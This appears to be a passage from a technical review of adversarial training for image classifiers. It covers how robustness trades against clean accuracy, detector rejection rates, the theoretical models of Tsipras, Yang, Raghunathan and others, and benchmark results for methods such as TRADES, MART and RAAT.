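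ViT-B has four times as many weights as ViT-S but lost almost as much accuracy. Other comparisons of network size give mixed results. In *Robust Alignment*, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 87.49% on CIFAR-10 after PGD training, compared with 82.92% for the smaller ResNet-18. Compared with Bunzel's figures for ordinarily trained networks, the gap is 8.5 points for the WideResNet and 10.1 for the ResNet. But on CIFAR-100, the WideResNet's gap is 20.8 points, compared with 15.7 for a small PreActResNet-18 trained with PGD and weight averaging. A larger network usually has higher clean accuracy after adversarial training, but size also helps in ordinary training, so the gap doesn't reliably shrink. These comparisons combine results from different groups' code, so differences of a point or two mean little.

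Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on images degraded by noise or blur. At the most severe level of corruption, the ViT-B network from the SAFT tests scored 77.0% on CIFAR-10 before adversarial training and 69.6% afterwards. On TinyImageNet, its accuracy fell from 35.2% to 19.5%. Croce and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adversarially trained networks tended to do better on corrupted images than ordinary ones. The ViT-B network was pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have started with features that cope well with corruption, and adversarial training may have damaged them.

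### Clean accuracy after reverse cross-entropy training

Pang and colleagues trained two networks on each dataset with cross-entropy (CE) and with RCE. They turned the detector off for this test, so that every image received a label. These are the error rates:

| Network | MNIST, CE | MNIST, RCE | CIFAR-10, CE | CIFAR-10, RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 0.38% | 0.29% | 7.13% | 7.02% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.36% | 0.32% | 6.49% | 6.60% |

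On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, RCE made 11 fewer mistakes than ordinary cross-entropy training with ResNet-32 and 11 more with ResNet-56. Pang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and retraining from a different random start could easily change the totals by that much. An error rate near 7% also has a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points, or 26 mistakes, from the choice of test images alone.

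The results are still good evidence that RCE avoids the large drop in clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training, at least with ten classes. Pang and colleagues used the same learning rates and other settings for both loss functions, so RCE didn't need special tuning to reach similar accuracy. With a hundred or a thousand classes, RCE's gradients are much weaker, and the drop could be larger.

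### Ordinary images that the detector rejects

A detector sometimes returns "not sure" for an ordinary photograph that the network would have labelled correctly. With the detector off, the RCE-trained ResNet-32 labels 9,298 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Suppose a detector returns "not sure" for 500 of the 10,000, including 100 that the network would have mislabelled. The system then labels 8,898 images correctly and 602 incorrectly.

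With the detector, the share of all images that get the right label falls from 93.0% to 89.0%. Accuracy on the accepted images rises from 93.0% to 93.7%, because the detector rejects some of the mistakes. Reporting only accuracy on accepted images can make it seem that a detector doesn't reduce clean accuracy, so a paper should also report the share of images rejected.

Pang and colleagues don't report that share for any threshold. The median density they set as the target in their white-box test is too strict for practical use, but a looser threshold would let more attacks through. How much clean accuracy RCE loses in practice depends on the threshold, and the published results don't help anyone choose one.

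### Why the AUC doesn't give the rejection rate

The AUC summarises how well a score separates ordinary images from adversarial examples across all thresholds, while a working detector uses only one.

To see how much this can hide, suppose that the scores of ordinary images and of adversarial examples both follow bell curves with the same spread. The AUC then fixes the distance between the curves. With a threshold that catches 95% of attacks, the share of ordinary images rejected is

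$$\Phi\big(1.645 - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the AUC runs from 0 to 1. Putting in the published K-density results for CIFAR-10 gives these hypothetical rejection rates:

| Attack | AUC, CE | Rejected, CE | AUC, RCE | Rejected, RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.3 | 23% | 98.2 | 9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 75.4 | 75% | 91.8 | 37% |

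On these assumptions, a detector with an AUC of 98.2 still rejects about one ordinary image in eleven. If instead 1.8% of ordinary images scored below every adversarial example and the rest scored above all of them, a detector with the same AUC could catch every attack while rejecting only that 1.8%. The real scores may follow neither pattern, so the only way to know the rejection rate is to measure it.

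The selection of images also limits what the AUCs show. Pang and colleagues calculated them only from images that the network labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards, which leaves out the 7% of test images that it mislabels without any attack. Many of these may have low density. A working detector would then reject more images than the AUC sample suggests, although refusing to label the mislabelled images would be an advantage.

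When attacks are rare, even a modest rejection rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 10 of every 10,000 images are adversarial, a detector that rejects 9% of ordinary images raises about 900 false alarms while catching nine or ten attacks. If a car's autopilot handed back control that often, the driver would soon stop using it.

### A case where robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues explain the cost of adversarial training with a simple model. There are two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and $d$ weak features, each of which contains only a trace of information:

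$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\frac{3y}{\sqrt{d}},\, 1\Big)$$

With $d$ = 10,000, each weak feature has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03 and a standard deviation of 1, so on its own it is barely better than chance. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the mean of the average is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that returns the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time, much better than the strong feature alone.

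An attacker with an L-infinity budget can shift every weak feature in the wrong direction at once. A budget of 0.06, twice the mean, moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is almost unaffected, because changing its sign would take a budget of 1. The cost of robustness therefore depends on the budget:

| Budget | Robust accuracy from the weak features | Robust accuracy from the strong feature |
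|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

Up to a perturbation budget of about 0.014, the more robust of these two classifiers is also at least as accurate on clean images. Above that budget, the more robust classifier is nearly five points less accurate on clean images than the other.

A cleverer classifier can't escape the conflict at a budget of 0.06. Call the classes truck and car, and consider an input whose strong feature indicates a truck while its weak features indicate a car. It could be an unaltered car with a misleading strong feature, as 5% of cars have. It could also be a truck with a correct strong feature, as 95% of trucks have, whose weak features an attacker has shifted. The attack reproduces the weak features of a car exactly, so no classifier can tell these cases apart. Answering "truck"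 sacrifices the unaltered cars to save the attacked trucks, at a rate of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. This leads to the bound that Tsipras and colleagues prove for any classifier:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le 19 \times (1 - \text{clean accuracy})$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, and to 95% when clean accuracy is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves. More training data wouldn't raise these limits, since they also apply to a classifier built using the exact probabilities.

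In the model, only the strong feature stays useful under attack, and it is wrong 5% of the time. Real photographs may contain much better robust information, since people can recognise trucks without using faint pixel patterns. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore such patterns. They add that networks may depend on weak features even when perfect robust ones exist, in which case adversarial training would still reduce clean accuracy.

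They looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers on MNIST. A classifier trained on only the pixels that correlated well with the label was robust without adversarial training. Adding the less informative pixels raised its clean accuracy but made it less robust.

### Classes that are far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict in common image datasets. It found that even the closest images from different classes were more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart.

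With that much separation, a classifier can be accurate and robust by returning the class of the nearest known image. Suppose every truck image is more than 16/255 from every car image, and an attacker changes a truck image by 8/255. The altered image is within 8/255 of the original truck and more than 8/255 from every car, so the classifier still labels it a truck.

The argument assumes that the classifier has access to every possible image of a truck or car. With only 50,000 training images, the nearest one to a new photograph of a truck may well show something else. The separation was also measured on a finite sample, and a larger one could contain closer pairs. Yang and colleagues show that a robust and accurate classifier can exist, and attribute the observed loss of accuracy to training methods that don't make networks smooth enough or don't generalise well.

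The Tsipras model violates the separation assumption, because a shift of 0.06 turns a typical truck into a typical car whose strong feature is misleading. If CIFAR-10 images are well separated, the model describes how trained networks tend to behave, not a limit on what a classifier could do on that dataset.

### Too little training data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan et al., 2020) shows that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when the best classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The paper studies noiseless linear regression and assumes that adversarial changes to an input never alter its correct output. The harm arises because a small training set doesn't determine all the weights.

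For example, suppose inputs have three values, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the correct output is $2a + 2c$. The only training example is (1, 0, 0), with output 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and the usual method picks the smallest, (2, 0, 0). The error on a new input is then $2c$. Add an altered copy of the example, (0, 1, 1), whose correct output is also 2. The smallest weights that fit both are (2, 1, 1), and the error becomes $b - c$. If $b$ and $c$ vary independently around zero, with average squares of 1 and 0.1, the average squared error rises from 0.4 to 1.1. The altered copy has the correct output, but fitting it puts weight on $b$, which varies a lot and has no effect on the true output.

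With enough ordinary examples, the method would find the weights (2, 0, 2), which classify both original and altered inputs correctly. On this account, the drop in accuracy should disappear as the training set grows. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training instead began to lower accuracy as they added images. But their largest training sets were only the standard ones, and larger sets have reduced the drop in accuracy.

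### Richer classifiers

The conflict between robustness and clean accuracy could also come from classifiers that are too simple. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) argues this by constructing classification problems where a simple classifier does well on ordinary inputs and even on randomly perturbed ones, but every simple classifier fails under attack. The simple classifier with the lowest adversarial loss does very badly on ordinary inputs. A robust classifier exists for these problems, but it may have to be exponentially more complex. This fits the failure of PGD training on Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks.

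Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, start from the opposite extreme and allow any division of the inputs into two classes. They compare two of these divisions. One is the Bayes classifier, $A_0$, which assigns each input to its more probable class and therefore has the highest possible clean accuracy. The other, $A_\epsilon$, has the lowest possible error under attack. They prove that within any bounded region

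$$\text{distance}(A_\epsilon, A_0) \le \begin{cases} C\,\epsilon & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ is smooth} \\ C\sqrt{\epsilon} & \text{if it has corners} \end{cases}$$

The distance is the furthest that either classifier's region for a class extends beyond the other's. Halving the budget halves the limit if the boundary is smooth and reduces it by about 29% if the boundary has corners.

A one-dimensional example shows why the boundary moves at all. Near $x = 0$, let the density of trucks be $0.5 + 2x$ and that of cars be $0.5 - x$. Trucks are more common to the right of zero, so the Bayes boundary is at zero. An attacker who can move inputs by $\epsilon$ can push trucks across a boundary at $t$ from as far away as $t + \epsilon$, and cars from $t - \epsilon$. The best robust boundary balances the two densities at those points:

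$$0.5 + 2(t + \epsilon) = 0.5 - (t - \epsilon) \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = -\frac{\epsilon}{3}$$

With a budget of 0.03, the boundary moves by 0.01. Only inputs between −0.01 and 0 get a different label, and the two classes are almost equally common there, so the loss of clean accuracy is tiny.

The theorem limits how far the boundary moves, but not the loss of accuracy. In the Tsipras model, shifting every weak feature by 0.06 is enough to make nearly every input look like the other class. Morris and colleagues describe that model as a result about linear classifiers, but the bound of 19 to 1 holds for all classifiers, including nonlinear ones. The two results don't contradict each other, because the theorem requires densities that vary continuously and the strong feature in the Tsipras model takes only two values.

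The theorem also requires every point to be a possible input, and the gap between the two densities to grow steadily with distance from the boundary. If classes have empty space between them, as Yang and colleagues argue, that requirement fails. The constant $C$ depends on the unknown densities and, for a smooth boundary, grows in proportion to the number of input values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. With a budget of 8/255, the limit could easily be too loose to be useful for a real network.

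A version of the theorem for finite training sets requires at least about $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits. The theorem makes it more plausible that a network can in principle be robust without losing much accuracy, but it doesn't show how to train such a network on 50,000 photographs.

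### More data and different losses

Extra training data has raised clean and robust accuracy together. On RobustBench, the TRADES network has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08%. A slightly smaller network that also learned from about 500,000 unlabelled images reaches 89.69% and 59.53%, respectively. This supports the view that a shortage of data causes part of the loss in clean accuracy.

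The most robust models, many of which combine large networks with synthetic images, have continued this trend. Bunzel's ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity group have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98. Across published models, higher robustness often comes with higher clean accuracy, but the two conflict when the network and the data stay the same. Those ten models are still 5.85 points below the best ordinary network on average, and the corresponding gap on CIFAR-100 is 21.2 points.

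Changing the loss mostly exchanges one kind of accuracy for the other. In the SAFT tests on CIFAR-10, full adversarial training of ViT-B gave these results:

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| TRADES | 86.24% | 41.38% |
| MART | 75.91% | 44.73% |

MART gained 3.6 points of robust accuracy over PGD training but lost 9.1 points of clean accuracy. Methods that save memory also lowered clean accuracy. SAFT, which trains only about 5% of the weights, lowered it from 85.04% to 82.55%, and LoRA lowered it to 79.51%.

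Another approach, used by MixedNUTS, is to combine a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity group, at about 95.2%, but is still 4.27 points below the best ordinary network.

### Smaller attacks on images near the boundary

*Robust Alignment* tries to reduce the loss of clean accuracy by changing which images receive the full attack during training. Wang and colleagues identified training images that the network labelled correctly but that an attack could flip with a perturbation smaller than 0.8/255, a tenth of the budget. Weakening the training attack on these images improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robustness, whereas weakening it on the other images badly damaged robustness. Full-strength attacks on images so close to the decision boundary apparently complicate the boundary while adding little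 robustness.

The RAAT method therefore uses a weaker attack on those images. It also adds a second term to the loss. For each photograph, it makes two randomly cropped or otherwise modified versions, attacks both, and blends the results. The second term penalizes the network when its prediction for the blend differs from its predictions for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions. This encourages predictions to change gradually between nearby images.

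Each figure below is an average of three runs, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second.

| Dataset | Network | PGD training | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
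| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

Robust accuracy rose in all six comparisons. Clean accuracy rose clearly in four and stayed about the same for the WideResNet on both CIFAR datasets. The gains in clean accuracy are small compared with the loss from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, RAAT recovered 0.8 points of the roughly 10-point gap between the adversarially trained ResNet-18 and an ordinary one. The largest gain, on CIFAR-100, only brought clean accuracy to 58.53%, the same as an earlier method called Cons-AT reached in the same tests.

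Wang and colleagues also added their method to a stronger training procedure, ReBAT, using a PreActResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.72% to 51.65%. They rank methods by the plain average of the two accuracies, and theirs comes first with 67.2%. An older method that combines distillation with weight averaging scores 66.9%, with higher clean accuracy (84.06%) and lower accuracy under AutoAttack (49.82%). The average suits a system in which half of all images are adversarial. If fewer than about 42% are adversarial, the older method labels more images correctly.
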